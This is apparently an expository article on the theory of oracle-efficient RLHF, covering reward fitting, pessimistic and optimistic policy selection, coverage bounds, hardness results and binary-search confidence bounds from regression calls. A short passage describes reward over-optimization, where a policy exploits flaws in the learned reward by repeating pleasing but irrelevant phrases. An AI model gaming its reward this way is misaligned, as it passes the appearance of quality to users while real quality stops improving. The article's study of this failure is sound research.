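# Oracle-efficient RLHF: pessimism and optimism through regression, likelihood and policy-optimization calls

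## What problem do these reductions solve?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Annotators compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, a second model learns from those comparisons to score answers, and further training makes the language model more likely to give answers that score well. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes RLHF as the dominant method for aligning large language models with what users want.

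The scores are estimates, and they are least reliable for the kinds of answers that annotators rarely compared. In learning theory's remedy, the learner keeps every scoring function that fits the comparisons reasonably well. It prepares for the worst of these functions if the data are final, and tries out the most promising if more comparisons can follow. Theorists can prove that this works, but nobody knows how to search through all the neural networks that fit a set of comparisons. Oracle-efficient algorithms avoid this search. They are designed to give comparable guarantees using only standard procedures such as regression, maximum likelihood, policy optimization and sampling, each treated as a black box, or oracle.

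### From comparisons to a reward function

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. One model's response is "Jacob Zuma". Another model's response names Cyril Ramaphosa and includes a note that political positions can change. The annotator prefers the second response. This judgement is one data point, made up of a prompt x, a winning response and a losing response. A policy π is a rule that assigns a probability π(y|x) to each response y given a prompt x, so a language model is a policy.

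Most of the theory assumes that every response has a true reward r⋆(x, y), which nobody observes, and that annotators choose according to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y beats y′) = σ(r⋆(x, y) − r⋆(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two equally good responses each win half the time. A response that is better by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one that is better by 3 wins 95%. The learner has a set of candidate reward functions, the reward class, which might contain every setting of a neural network's weights. Each candidate r has a log-likelihood

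L(r) = Σ log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)),

with the sum running over all n comparisons. The candidate with the highest L is the maximum-likelihood estimate (MLE), r̂. In practice, as Liu and colleagues explain, engineers take a pretrained language model, swap its output layer for one that produces a single number, and fit the result to the comparisons by gradient descent.

The formula depends only on differences between rewards. Adding the same amount to every response's reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the rewards' absolute level. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) note in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that the likelihood has a unique maximizer only once the reward of one reference response is fixed.

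In the offline setting, the learner receives all n comparisons at the start and must return a policy without asking for more. The online setting has T rounds. In each round, the learner chooses which policies to draw two responses from, the feedback source (a person, or a model standing in for one) picks the better response, and the learner updates. Real projects often fall in between. For example, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, point to developers who release a new model about once a week to gather new comparisons.

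### The objective and its solution

Given a reward function, the obvious aim is a policy with high expected reward. Pursued alone, that aim leads the policy to exploit flaws in the learned reward, and so RLHF adds a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model from which training starts. The KL-regularized objective is

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y comes from π, the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far π has moved from π_ref, and β > 0 sets the price of moving. If the policy may be any distribution at all, the best one has a closed form:

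π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

This is the reference policy with each response reweighted by exp(r/β), and Z(x) is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is optimal because the objective for each prompt equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_r), and the second term vanishes only when π equals π_r. One extra unit of reward multiplies a response's odds by e^(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Training is still needed because Z(x) sums over every possible response. Zeng and colleagues therefore treat the objective as one to solve approximately, with policy-gradient methods such as PPO.

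Standard RLHF fits r̂ and then optimizes this objective as if r̂ were the true reward. Theorists call this the plug-in or greedy method. Its characteristic failure is over-optimization. According to Xiong and colleagues, the learned reward agrees with real quality early in training, while the responses still resemble those that annotators compared. Later, the policy produces responses that the data do not cover. The learned reward keeps rising, but real quality no longer rises with it, sometimes because the model has learned to repeat pleasing but irrelevant phrases.

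### Pessimism and optimism

The alternative is to take the whole range of plausible rewards seriously. The confidence set S contains every r in the class whose log-likelihood lies within a margin ζ of the best:

S = { r : L(r) ≥ L(r̂) − ζ }.

Write V(π; r) for the expected reward of policy π when r is the reward function, and choose a baseline policy π_base. The pessimistic problem is

max over π, min over r in S, of V(π; r) − V(π_base; r) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

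The learner looks for the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over the baseline across all plausible rewards. Comparisons don't determine the absolute level of reward, so the learner subtracts the baseline's value to cancel it. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, posed the problem in this form without the KL term (β = 0). They recommend using the policy that produced one side of the comparisons as the baseline.

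The optimistic problem replaces the minimum by a maximum:

max over π, max over r in S, of V(π; r) − V(π_base; r) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Choosing the policy that could turn out best would be reckless offline, but online it is a way to explore, because the learner then collects comparisons on that policy. If the policy is not as good as hoped, the new comparisons rule out the reward functions that made it look good. Published algorithms often use other forms of optimism. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists two: adding a bonus to the estimated values, and drawing the second response of each pair from a policy chosen to differ from the first where uncertainty is greatest.

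### Three responses, six candidate rewards

Suppose one prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. Response A has reward 0 by convention. The reward of B is either −0.4 or 0, and the reward of C is −1, 0 or 1, so there are six candidate reward functions. Annotators preferred A to B in 60 of 100 comparisons. They compared C with A only twice and preferred C both times.

The hundred A–B comparisons add 60 log σ(−r(B)) + 40 log σ(r(B)) to the log-likelihood, and the two C–A comparisons add 2 log σ(r(C)).

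| r(B) | r(C) | From A–B | From C–A | Log-likelihood | Gap to best | In S when ζ = 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 1 | −67.30 | −0.63 | −67.93 | 0 | yes |
| −0.4 | 0 | −67.30 | −1.39 | −68.69 | 0.76 | yes |
| −0.4 | −1 | −67.30 | −2.63 | −69.93 | 2.00 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | −69.31 | −0.63 | −69.94 | 2.01 | yes |
| 0 | 0 | −69.31 | −1.39 | −70.70 | 2.77 | yes |
| 0 | −1 | −69.31 | −2.63 | −71.94 | 4.01 | no |

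When β = 0, the plug-in method picks C, because the MLE is the top row, where C has reward 1. Optimism also picks C, because 1 is the highest reward that any response has in S. Pessimism, with A as the baseline, picks A. Always answering A guarantees a value of 0, while always answering B could be worth −0.4 and always answering C could be worth −1. Mixing does not help, because the third row has both of these low values, so any policy that puts weight on B or C has a negative value there.

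Two wins out of two are weak evidence that C is better than A. A response whose reward is 1 lower than A's would still win both comparisons about 7% of the time, so the pessimistic learner does not pick C. With ζ still at 3, four straight wins for C would rule out r(C) = −1 and leave the learner indifferent between A and C. Eight straight wins would also rule out r(C) = 0, and the learner would then pick C.

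The choice of baseline also affects the result, because pessimism favours the baseline. If the learner had measured everything against C, then C would score exactly 0 under every reward, A could score as low as −1, and a pessimistic learner would have picked C.

With a KL penalty, each policy spreads its probability across the responses instead of picking one. For β = 1 and a reference policy that gives each response probability 1/3, the pessimistic policy puts 49% on A and 18% on C, the plug-in policy puts 62% on C, and the optimistic policy puts 58% on C. C's share is slightly lower under the optimistic policy than under the plug-in policy because optimism also raises B's estimated reward to account for uncertainty.

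### The offline guarantee, and what coverage contributes

Zhan and colleagues proved that the pessimistic policy π̂ is nearly as good as any policy the data cover. They assume realizability (r⋆ belongs to the class) and rewards between 0 and R. For a class of M candidates, and with ζ of order log(M/δ), their theorem says that with probability at least 1 − δ every target policy π_tar satisfies

V(π_tar; r⋆) − V(π̂; r⋆) ≤ constant · C(π_tar) · κ · √(log(M/δ)/n).

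To come within ε of the target, the learner needs on the order of C²κ² log(M/δ)/ε² comparisons. For an infinite class, M becomes the number of functions needed to approximate the class. Under Bradley–Terry, κ = 2 + e^R + e^(−R), so κ² is about 26 at R = 1 and above 22,000 at R = 5. It grows this quickly because a response that is far better than another wins nearly every time, and the outcomes then carry little information about how much better it is.

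The proof first shows that the true reward r⋆ is likely to stay in S. The likelihood ratio between a wrong reward and r⋆ has expected value 1, so the wrong reward's log-likelihood exceeds that of r⋆ by more than ζ with probability at most e^(−ζ). In the example above there are five wrong rewards, so ζ = 3 keeps r⋆ in S with probability at least 1 − 5e^(−3), or about 0.75. The proof then shows that the reward differences under every reward in S are close to those under r⋆, on average over pairs like those in the data.

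The last step uses pessimism. Write G(π; r) for V(π; r) − V(π_base; r). Then

G(π̂; r⋆) ≥ min over S of G(π̂; r) ≥ min over S of G(π_tar; r).

The first inequality holds because r⋆ is in S, and the second because π̂ maximizes the minimum. The remaining term is the error of a single plausible reward on π_tar, so the learner doesn't need an accurate estimate for π̂. The plug-in method doesn't have this protection in general. It must also control how much r̂ overestimates the value of π̂, which it selected because r̂ assigns it a high value. However, Wu and colleagues proved that a KL term can provide a different form of protection.

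The rewards in S are accurate on the pairs in the data, but the bound requires them to be accurate on responses from π_tar. The coverage coefficient C(π_tar) relates these two kinds of accuracy. It is the largest value, over all r in the class, of r's average error about the target's advantage over the baseline, divided by r's root-mean-square error on the data pairs. If the baseline produced one side of each pair and a policy μ produced the other, C(π_tar) is at most √ρ, where ρ is the largest value of π_tar(y|x)/μ(y|x). In the three-response example, every pair contains A, with B as the other response in 100 cases and C in 2. This makes ρ 1.02 for a policy that always answers B and 51 for one that always answers C, so the bound requires fifty times as many comparisons to compete with the second policy.

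If the target is the baseline, the coefficient is 0, so the pessimistic policy is at least as good as the baseline whenever the truth is in S, no matter how little data there is. This is why the pessimistic learner in the example stayed with A.

No algorithm can avoid the dependence on coverage. Zhan and colleagues constructed problems on which every method has an error of at least the order of √((ρ − 1)/n) once n is large. They also showed that the data must cover whole responses. In a small version of their construction, each response has two tokens, each either a or b, and the data contain only "ab" and "ba", so each token appears in each position. The reward is either the number of a's or the number of b's, which makes the best response "aa" in the first case and "bb" in the second. Both responses in the data earn one point in either case, so the comparisons are coin flips, and no number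 of them can show which reward is correct.

### Why listing stops working

The example was easy because its six candidates fit in a table. The same method works for any small class. The learner computes each candidate's log-likelihood, discards those more than ζ below the highest, and uses the rest to choose a policy. For optimism, it finds the best policy for each remaining reward and keeps the pair with the highest value. For pessimism, it maximizes the minimum of finitely many functions, each concave in the response probabilities, which is a routine convex problem when there are few responses.

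With M candidate reward functions, the number of comparisons needed grows with log M, while the work of listing the candidates grows with M. A reward function with 20 parameters and ten possible settings for each gives 10^20 candidates. The logarithm of that number is about 46, which is manageable in the statistical bound, but going through the whole list is impractical. Neural reward models can have billions of parameters, which makes the list far longer.

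The worst case is easier to compute for some structured classes. For example, if the reward is linear in a known feature vector, the learner can replace S with an ellipsoid around the MLE. The worst case is then the estimated value minus a multiple of an uncertainty term, which is larger when the data cover the policy's average features poorly. Xiong and colleagues use this form, and *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) sets up the same worst-case objective for linear rewards. Kang and Oh (2025) note in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that some online algorithms for linear rewards must still find the two policies whose average features differ most in the uncertain directions, a search they call intractable.

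For neural networks, the pessimistic problem requires a nested search. Given one policy, the learner has to find, among all networks that fit the comparisons to within ζ, the one that rates this policy lowest relative to the baseline. Then it has to change the policy and repeat the search. If gradient descent stops at a reward that is bad for the policy when a worse one also fits, the learner overestimates the policy's guaranteed value, and the first inequality in the chain above fails. Zhan and colleagues call this step computationally hard in general. Kang and Oh find the same obstacle in later offline work that penalizes a policy by the width of the confidence set, since computing that width also requires a search over S.

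Complexity theory gives some reason to think that no fast general method exists. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) studies smooth functions that one player minimizes and another maximizes, without assuming convexity or concavity. Deciding whether even an approximate min–max point exists is NP-hard. A weaker, local kind of solution always exists, but finding it is complete for PPAD, a class that includes computing Nash equilibria and has no known fast algorithm. Ordinary minimization is much easier, since gradient descent finds an approximate local minimum in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε.

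The PPAD result originally needed constraints that tie the two players' choices together. RLHF has no such constraints, since the likelihood constraint restricts the reward but not the policy. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) proves hardness even when each player moves freely in its own box. Unless PPAD problems turn out to be easy, this rules out a fast method that finds min–max points for every smooth function. Because the result is worst-case, it does not prove that the reward models people train lead to hard instances. It also concerns min–max points, whereas pessimism needs only a good policy. In practice, gradient methods on min–max problems tend to cycle, as Bernasconi and Castiglioni note.

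Optimism chooses the reward and the policy to maximize the same objective, but the search is still difficult because the best policy changes with the reward. After substituting the closed-form policy, the objective becomes β log Z(x) minus the baseline's value, and Z(x) is again a sum over all responses.

Practitioners instead train several reward models and combine their scores cautiously. This amounts to listing a handful of members of S and hoping that the dangerous ones are among them. Zhan and colleagues suggest turning the likelihood constraint into a penalty and alternating gradient steps on the policy and the reward, but their theorem covers only the exact solution of the original problem, not the result of those steps.

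### What a reduction is

A reduction replaces the search over S with calls to procedures that people already run, such as fitting a reward model to labelled data or optimizing a policy against one fixed reward. The algorithm specifies which comparisons, weights and reward to use in each call and how to combine the outputs. The proof shows that if every call returns a solution within a stated error, the final policy comes within ε of the target after a number of calls polynomial in quantities such as 1/ε and the coverage coefficient. Xiong and colleagues mention an early example from 2023, a framework that converts algorithms for ordinary reinforcement learning, where rewards are observed, into algorithms for online RLHF.

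Oracle calls range from regression on a fixed batch to sampling from a model. The reduction never makes the called procedure fast, and fitting a neural network by maximum likelihood can be hard in the worst case. But engineers run such fits every day and can check the results on held-out comparisons. Nobody has an equally simple way to check that a reward network is the worst one consistent with the data.

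## What counts as an admissible oracle?

A count of oracle calls means little unless there are limits on what an oracle may do. If an oracle could take the comparisons and the margin ζ and return the solution of the pessimistic max–min problem, pessimism would take one call. Any other algorithm could be reduced to one call in the same way, by assuming an oracle that solves its problem. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024), in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, raise this problem for reinforcement learning generally. With a strong enough oracle, all the problems they study look equally tractable. They also object that almost every new algorithm in their area comes with its own set of oracles, which makes the algorithms hard to compare.

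To estimate how much work a strong oracle can hide, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) work out in *Breaking the Computational Barrier* how many calls to a supervised-learning oracle would replace it. A supervised-learning oracle takes a class of functions, a source of labelled examples and a simple loss such as squared error, and it returns a function whose expected loss is within a set tolerance of the best in the class. The definition excludes constrained problems and nested problems. They do this for strong oracles that other researchers assume, including "constrained planning", which finds the highest value that any model in a confidence set gives to each action. Constrained planning is the optimistic search over S in another setting.

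In multi-step problems where d features describe each transition, evaluating a fixed policy takes one supervised-learning call. The best known method for constrained planning searches a grid of candidate models, and the number of calls it makes grows roughly like 2^(d²), which is about 10^30 at d = 10. This is an upper bound, so a better method might need far fewer calls.

### The definition of oracle-efficiency

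In the oracle model of computation, an algorithm never looks inside the function class. It does ordinary arithmetic, stores data and passes optimization problems to the oracles, which return functions. Dann, Agarwal and colleagues (2018), in *On Oracle-Efficient PAC RL with Rich Observations*, gave a formal definition for an agent that sees images or text and has to learn which actions earn reward. The agent has a class of policies and a class of value functions, which predict future reward from what the agent sees. Three oracles search these classes:

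- The cost-sensitive classification oracle takes n observations, each with a cost for every available action. It returns a policy whose average cost is within ε_sub of the lowest in the class.
- The linear-program oracle maximizes a weighted sum of values, Σ αᵢ g(xᵢ), over the value functions g, subject to limits on other sums of the same form. The function it returns is within ε_sub of the best and breaks each limit by at most ε_feas.
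- The least-squares oracle takes observations with numerical labels and returns the value function with the smallest squared error.

An algorithm is oracle-efficient if polynomially many basic operations and calls to these oracles are enough to run it.

Dann and colleagues' own algorithm, VALOR, meets the definition when the current hidden state and action determine the next hidden state. VALOR explores a tree of action sequences. Before exploring a new branch, it calls the linear-program oracle twice to find the highest and lowest values that any function consistent with earlier data gives to the next state. If the two values agree, it skips the branch. With 10 hidden states per step, 10 steps and ε = 0.1, VALOR needs on the order of 10,000 classification calls, ignoring logarithmic factors, and each must be accurate to about one part in a million.

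Assuming a linear-program oracle is a stronger assumption than assuming a regression oracle. Huang and colleagues' definition would exclude it because it solves a constrained problem. It also comes close to the inner step of pessimism. For a fixed policy, the value relative to the baseline is a weighted sum of rewards, so only the likelihood constraint has the wrong form. Dann and colleagues argue that standard continuous optimization can handle such programs in practice. But a search that stops early would underestimate the gap between the highest and lowest values, and the same kind of failure makes the inner search in pessimism unreliable.

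The definition also rules out some algorithms. OLIVE, an algorithm from 2017, needs few samples in a much wider range of problems than VALOR does. In each round it picks the policy and value function with the highest predicted return among all pairs that fit the data. Dann and colleagues proved that this choice is NP-hard even when all the states and actions fit in a small table. The three oracles run in polynomial time on tables. The classification oracle, for example, only has to add up the losses of each action in each state and pick the action with the smallest total. If OLIVE could run with polynomially many oracle calls, it would therefore solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. So OLIVE is not oracle-efficient unless P = NP, and adding any other oracle that runs in polynomial time on tables would not change this.

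### The oracles that RLHF algorithms call

Single-turn RLHF is a contextual bandit problem, in which a learner sees a context (the prompt), takes one action (the response) and gets feedback on it. The table lists the oracles that algorithms for this setting use. The rates in the first two rows are for a class of M functions.

| Oracle | Input | Output | Accuracy guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline regression or MLE | A fixed batch of n examples or comparisons | One function | Average squared error of order log(M/δ)/n on new examples from the same source |
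| Online regression | Examples one at a time, in any order | A new function before each label | Total squared loss over T rounds within order log M of the best function's |
| Cost-sensitive classification | Prompts with a cost for each response | A policy | Average cost within a tolerance of the lowest |
| Biased likelihood | Comparisons, a policy π and a weight λ | One reward function | L(r) ± λ[V(π; r) − V(π_base; r)] within a tolerance of its maximum |
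| Policy optimization | A reward function, β and π_ref | A policy | KL-regularized objective within a tolerance of its maximum |
| Weak sampling | A prompt | A response | An exact draw from π_ref |
| Strong sampling | A prompt and the parameters of any policy in the class | A response | An exact draw from that policy |

Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Taming the Monster Every Context*, consider offline regression a milder assumption than online regression. Statisticians have proved offline guarantees for more function classes, and the algorithms are simpler. But the offline guarantee only covers examples like those in the batch. In the three-response example above, 100 comparisons involved A and B and only 2 involved C. A regression oracle can be accurate on average over those pairs and badly wrong about C. If the learner then compares C with A for 100 rounds, the online guarantee limits the total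 error over those rounds, while the old offline fit has no guarantee for them.

Foster, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Online Estimation via Offline Estimation*, asked whether a learner can build an online predictor out of offline fits. Standard online methods, such as exponential weights, keep a separate weight for every function in the class, which amounts to listing the class. Foster and colleagues proved that offline fits contain enough information, though using them adds a factor of about log M to the total error. A method that uses only the latest fit fails in general, and under standard complexity conjectures, every polynomial-time method does too. The exception they found is for problems where the learner estimates the whole distribution of the label, such as predicting who wins a comparison. For these problems, offline fits are enough whenever any efficient online algorithm exists.

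The biased-likelihood oracle fits the comparisons while pushing the value of a policy π up or down. With a minus sign it returns a plausible reward that is unfavourable to π, and with a plus sign it returns a favourable one. The weight λ plays the same role as the margin ζ, since a larger λ lets the fit move further from the MLE.

For policy optimization, Xiong and colleagues assume a "policy improvement oracle" that returns the closed-form policy π_r exactly. In practice they approximate it with PPO or direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Bandit researchers often assume a narrower oracle that finds the highest-scoring action when scores are linear in known features. *Interactive Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2023) reports good results for bandit algorithms on datasets with millions of actions. By comparison, a language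 model with a 50,000-token vocabulary has about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) introduced the two sampling oracles in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* They regard weak sampling as a minimal assumption, since language models already generate responses to prompts. Strong sampling is a more demanding assumption because, although reweighting the reference policy by exp(r/β) gives a well-defined distribution over whole responses, there may be no convenient way to generate from it token by token.

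### Five tests

There is no standard rule for which oracles a theorist may assume. The five tests below are a synthesis of the reasons researchers give for their own oracles and against other people's.

**One criterion is whether people already run the procedure as a training job.** Dann and colleagues justify cost-sensitive classification by reducing it to binary classification, for which many practical algorithms exist. Qin and Zhang point out that standard machine-learning libraries can perform regression. A max–min oracle does badly on this criterion, and Golowich and colleagues criticize published algorithms that rely on such oracles.

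**An admissible oracle still works on the problems that the algorithm constructs.** An algorithm may send the oracle something quite different from the original data. VALOR, for example, gives the action that the agent took a cost of −K times the return, where K is the number of actions, and gives every other action a cost of zero. *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (Rohatgi and Foster, 2025) distinguishes a learning oracle, which only has to succeed on independent examples whose labels follow some function in the class, from an optimization oracle, which has to find the best fit to any dataset. Success in training reward models on annotators' choices is evidence for a learning oracle. A biased-likelihood call needs something closer to an optimization oracle, because no annotator's choices produced the extra term.

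**The oracle runs in polynomial time for at least one simple class.** When rewards are linear in known features, r(x, y) = ⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩, the log-likelihood is concave in θ, so standard convex optimization finds the MLE. The value of a fixed policy is linear in θ, so the biased log-likelihood stays concave whether the bias is added or subtracted. This argument fails if the objective instead adds the value of the best policy for each θ, and Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi note that no polynomial-time method is known for one such loss, even with linear softmax policies. Passing this test is not sufficient. With linear rewards and few prompts and responses, the pessimistic max–min problem also passes, because it is concave in the policy and linear in θ over a convex set.

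**The oracle may return approximate answers.** No training run reaches the exact optimum, so a useful theorem has to bound the effect of errors in the oracle's answers. Qin and Zhang describe bandit algorithms whose total loss of reward is small whenever the regression error is small. Huang and colleagues record both the number of calls and the accuracy required, because the accuracy can matter more. The best known way to plan over H steps with their supervised-learning oracle takes only H calls, but the tolerance shrinks like ε²(AC)^(−2H), where A is the number of actions and C is a coverage constant. With ten steps and AC = 4, the tolerance is about ε² × 10^(−12), and nobody can fit a neural network that precisely.

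**The learning task is impossible without it.** If a solution to the whole task would also solve the oracle's problem, the assumption adds no difficulty that was not there already. For RLHF, the closed-form policy gives a simple argument of this kind. Let π be the optimal policy for r⋆. Then

r⋆(x, y) − r⋆(x, y′) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − β log[π(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x)].

Anyone who can compute this policy's probabilities can calculate every reward difference from them, and so predict every comparison. A policy within ε of the optimum has a KL divergence of at most ε/β from π. When this divergence is small, the formula is nearly right for most responses the policy gives, though it can be wrong for responses the policy rarely gives. Any method that solves the KL-regularized problem therefore also does some regression.

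### Is regression enough?

Golowich and colleagues study this question in block MDPs, a standard model of multi-step decision problems. At each step, the agent sees a rich observation, such as a camera image. An unknown decoder φ⋆, from a known class, maps the observation to one of a few hidden states. The hidden state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next hidden state.

In one-context regression, the learner gets independent examples (x, y), where the expected label given x is f(φ⋆(x)) for some unknown function f. It must predict that expectation with small squared error. Predicting future reward from an image is a typical case.

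Solving block MDPs requires this regression oracle, by an argument that Rohatgi and Foster recall. The argument turns a regression dataset into a two-step game. The agent sees x and guesses the label y by playing a number a between 0 and 1. The game then moves to a good state with probability 1 − (a − y)² and to a bad state otherwise. A policy that reaches the good state as often as possible is a good predictor, so an algorithm that solves block MDPs can also do the regression.

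But one-context regression is not sufficient. Golowich and colleagues' first result relies on learning parities with noise, a problem from cryptography. The task is to recover a secret bit string from the parities of random subsets of its bits, when each parity is wrong with probability 1/2 − δ, almost half the time. In their simplified construction, the hidden state is a single bit, and every observation contains a noisy parity with that bit added to it.

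A regression learner can cancel the hidden bit using labels that match it with probability 1/2 + α, which leaves parities with an error rate of 1/2 − 2αδ. An exploring agent has no labels, so it can only combine two observations that share the same hidden bit, and their combined noise gives an error rate of 1/2 − 2δ². With δ = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the agent's signal is a hundred times weaker than the regression learner's.

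Golowich and colleagues proved that, for any fixed power of the problem's size, there are block MDPs in which finding policies that reach all the hidden states takes at least that many times as long as regression. The proof assumes that a version of the parity problem is hard.

In their second result, the agent has a regression oracle and a reward to maximize. Under another cryptographic assumption, they construct block MDPs in which the agent still needs either exponential time or exponentially accurate answers from the oracle. The agent lacks useful labels for the regression. If two actions tend to lead to different hidden states, the agent can label each observation with the action that came before it, and a regression on those labels reveals something about the decoder. In the hard examples, every fixed sequence of actions leads to the same mixture of hidden states, so the labels are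 noise and the agent has nothing useful to submit to the oracle.

Rohatgi and Foster found an oracle that overcomes this. In two-context regression, each example has two observations and a label, (x₁, x₂, y), and the expected label is f(φ⋆(x₁), φ⋆(x₂)). This lets the agent make its own labels, with y = 1 when x₂ came after x₁ and y = 0 when x₂ came from a different episode. The fitted function shows which observations tend to follow which others. The agent uses it to group observations that behave alike, then trains a policy to reach each group. Rohatgi and Foster proved that this oracle is sufficient for exploring block MDPs, and that it is also necessary under a mild condition on the decoder class.

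One-context regression is enough for block MDPs if the agent can return to any observation it has seen before. Under a cryptographic assumption, the analogue of one-context regression is not enough for low-rank MDPs, a broader family that includes block MDPs, even when the agent can return to earlier observations.

### Which of these results apply to single-turn RLHF

The separation between exploration and regression requires several steps, and single-turn RLHF has only one. Golowich and colleagues show that with a single step, learning to act in these problems is computationally equivalent to regression, because choosing actions at random already explores. The shortage of labels also does not arise in RLHF, since annotators supply them.

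Reward fitting does not need the two-context result, even though each comparison involves two responses. The Bradley–Terry model already specifies how the two rewards combine, and the learner does not have to infer hidden states from observed transitions.

The one-step result is only partly reassuring, because random choice explores well with ten actions but not with 10^470 responses. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi show that even strong sampling cannot in general find good responses efficiently if the reference policy almost never produces them. Golowich and colleagues also reduce offline reinforcement learning to regression, but they assume data that cover every policy, whereas pessimism is meant for data that cover one good policy but not many others. Their results therefore show that regression is enough where the learner least needs pessimism or optimism.

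The multi-step results matter more for conversations and tool-using agents, where the user's next message or a website's reply depends on something the model cannot see. Writing a single response token by token is a much easier multi-step problem, because the next state is the existing text plus one token and a program can resume from any earlier point in the text. An agent on a live website often cannot return to an earlier state, so it lacks the ability that made one-context regression sufficient.

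### When fitting is itself hard

Even an ordinary oracle may have to solve an NP-hard problem. Suppose a class contains one policy for each way of setting k variables to true or false. Each observation is a clause, such as "v₁ or not v₂ or v₅", and a policy outputs "yes" if its setting makes the clause true. Each "no" has a cost of 1, so some policy has zero total cost exactly when some setting satisfies every clause. A cost-sensitive classification oracle for this class would therefore solve 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem.

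The difficulty comes from requiring the learner to return a function from the class, which theorists call proper learning. In improper learning, the learner may return any function, so here it could answer "yes" every time and incur no loss. Rohatgi and Foster note that proper learning is NP-hard for many classes, while researchers think improper learning is unlikely to be NP-hard. Their regression oracles are improper. But improper learning can also be intractable, and Golowich and colleagues say theorists believe it is for many useful classes, including neural networks.

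Such fits usually succeed in practice, so the oracle model sets aside the difficulty of fitting to isolate any difficulty the algorithm adds. An analysis without an oracle cannot separate the two. In Golowich and colleagues' setting, it would classify as intractable both block MDPs whose actions have deterministic outcomes and the examples they built to defeat regression. With a regression oracle, only the first group has an efficient algorithm.

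## Can a confidence bound be computed with regression calls?

Regression calls are enough to find the lowest or highest score that any member of the confidence set S gives to a single response. *Practical Contextual Bandits with Regression Oracles* (Foster, Agarwal and colleagues, 2018) does this with a binary search in which every step is an ordinary regression. It simplifies a method from *Active Learning for Cost-Sensitive Classification* (Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and colleagues, 2017), which was developed for learners that must limit how much feedback they request. Such a learner needs to know the range of plausible predictions so that it can request feedback only where they still differ.

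Both papers use numerical scores instead of comparisons. In Foster and colleagues' setting, the learner picks an action and sees a score between 0 and 1. A function is plausible if its total squared error on the data is within ζ of the lowest error in the class.

### The binary search

To find the lowest plausible score for response y to prompt x, to within a precision α:

1. Fit the class to the data and record the squared error.
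2. Add one artificial data point, which gives y the impossible score −1, and multiply its squared error by w/2.
3. Refit with the largest weight, w = ζ/α. The search now covers weights from 0 to ζ/α.
4. Refit with the weight halfway between the two ends, and measure the error on the real data only. If it exceeds the error from step 1 by ζ or more, the halfway weight becomes the new upper end. Otherwise it becomes the new lower end.
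5. Repeat step 4 until the fits at the two ends give y scores within α of each other, or until the two weights nearly coincide. Return the score from the upper end.

For the highest plausible score, the artificial score is 2. Both artificial scores lie outside the range of real scores, so the artificial point still pulls the regression's prediction toward its score even when that prediction is close to 0 or 1.

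Suppose annotators scored a response four times, with a mean of 0.6, and the reward class allows any score from 0 to 1. A prediction z has an excess squared error of 4(z − 0.6)², so with ζ = 0.25, the plausible scores run from 0.35 to 0.85. The search for the lower end with α = 0.01 goes as follows.

| Weight w | Fitted score | Excess error on real data | Next weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0 | largest |
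| 25 | 0 | 1.44 | lower |
| 12.5 | 0 | 1.44 | lower |
| 6.25 | 0 | 1.44 | lower |
| 3.125 | 0.151 | 0.808 | lower |
| 1.563 | 0.339 | 0.273 | lower |
| 0.781 | 0.458 | 0.081 | higher |
| 1.172 | 0.396 | 0.167 | higher |
| 1.367 | 0.366 | 0.218 | higher |
| 1.465 | 0.352 | 0.245 | higher |
| 1.514 | 0.345 | 0.259 | stop |

The exact answer, 0.35, corresponds to w = 2/1.35, or about 1.48. The search returns 0.345 after 11 regression calls. Foster and colleagues proved that O(log(1/α)) calls are enough when the class is convex. Here their bound is log₂(1.6³/α²), so the search takes at most 16 halvings at α = 0.01 and 22 at α = 0.001.

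### What convexity contributes

A class is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. Rewards that are linear in known features form a convex class if the set of allowed coefficients is convex. Neural networks of a fixed size generally don't form a convex class, because averaging the outputs of two networks usually requires a larger network.

Let φ(z) be the lowest error on the real data among functions that give y the score z. Each refit minimizes φ(z) + (w/2)(z + 1)², so where φ is smooth the fitted score satisfies −φ′(z) = w(z + 1). If the function class is convex, φ is convex too. Then as z falls from its best-fitting value toward −1, −φ′(z) grows and z + 1 shrinks, so w must rise. Every score between those two values therefore has a weight that produces it, and a binary search over weights also searches over scores.

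If the function class is not convex, the fitted score can jump as the weight w increases. For example, a class might contain only three functions, which give y scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 and have excess errors of 0, 0.24 and 0.30. With ζ = 0.25, the third function's error is too large, so the lowest plausible score is 0.4. But the best fit moves from 0.6 to 0.1 once w passes 0.44, and no weight gives 0.4. The search therefore returns 0.1, which is a valid lower bound for pessimism but lower than necessary.

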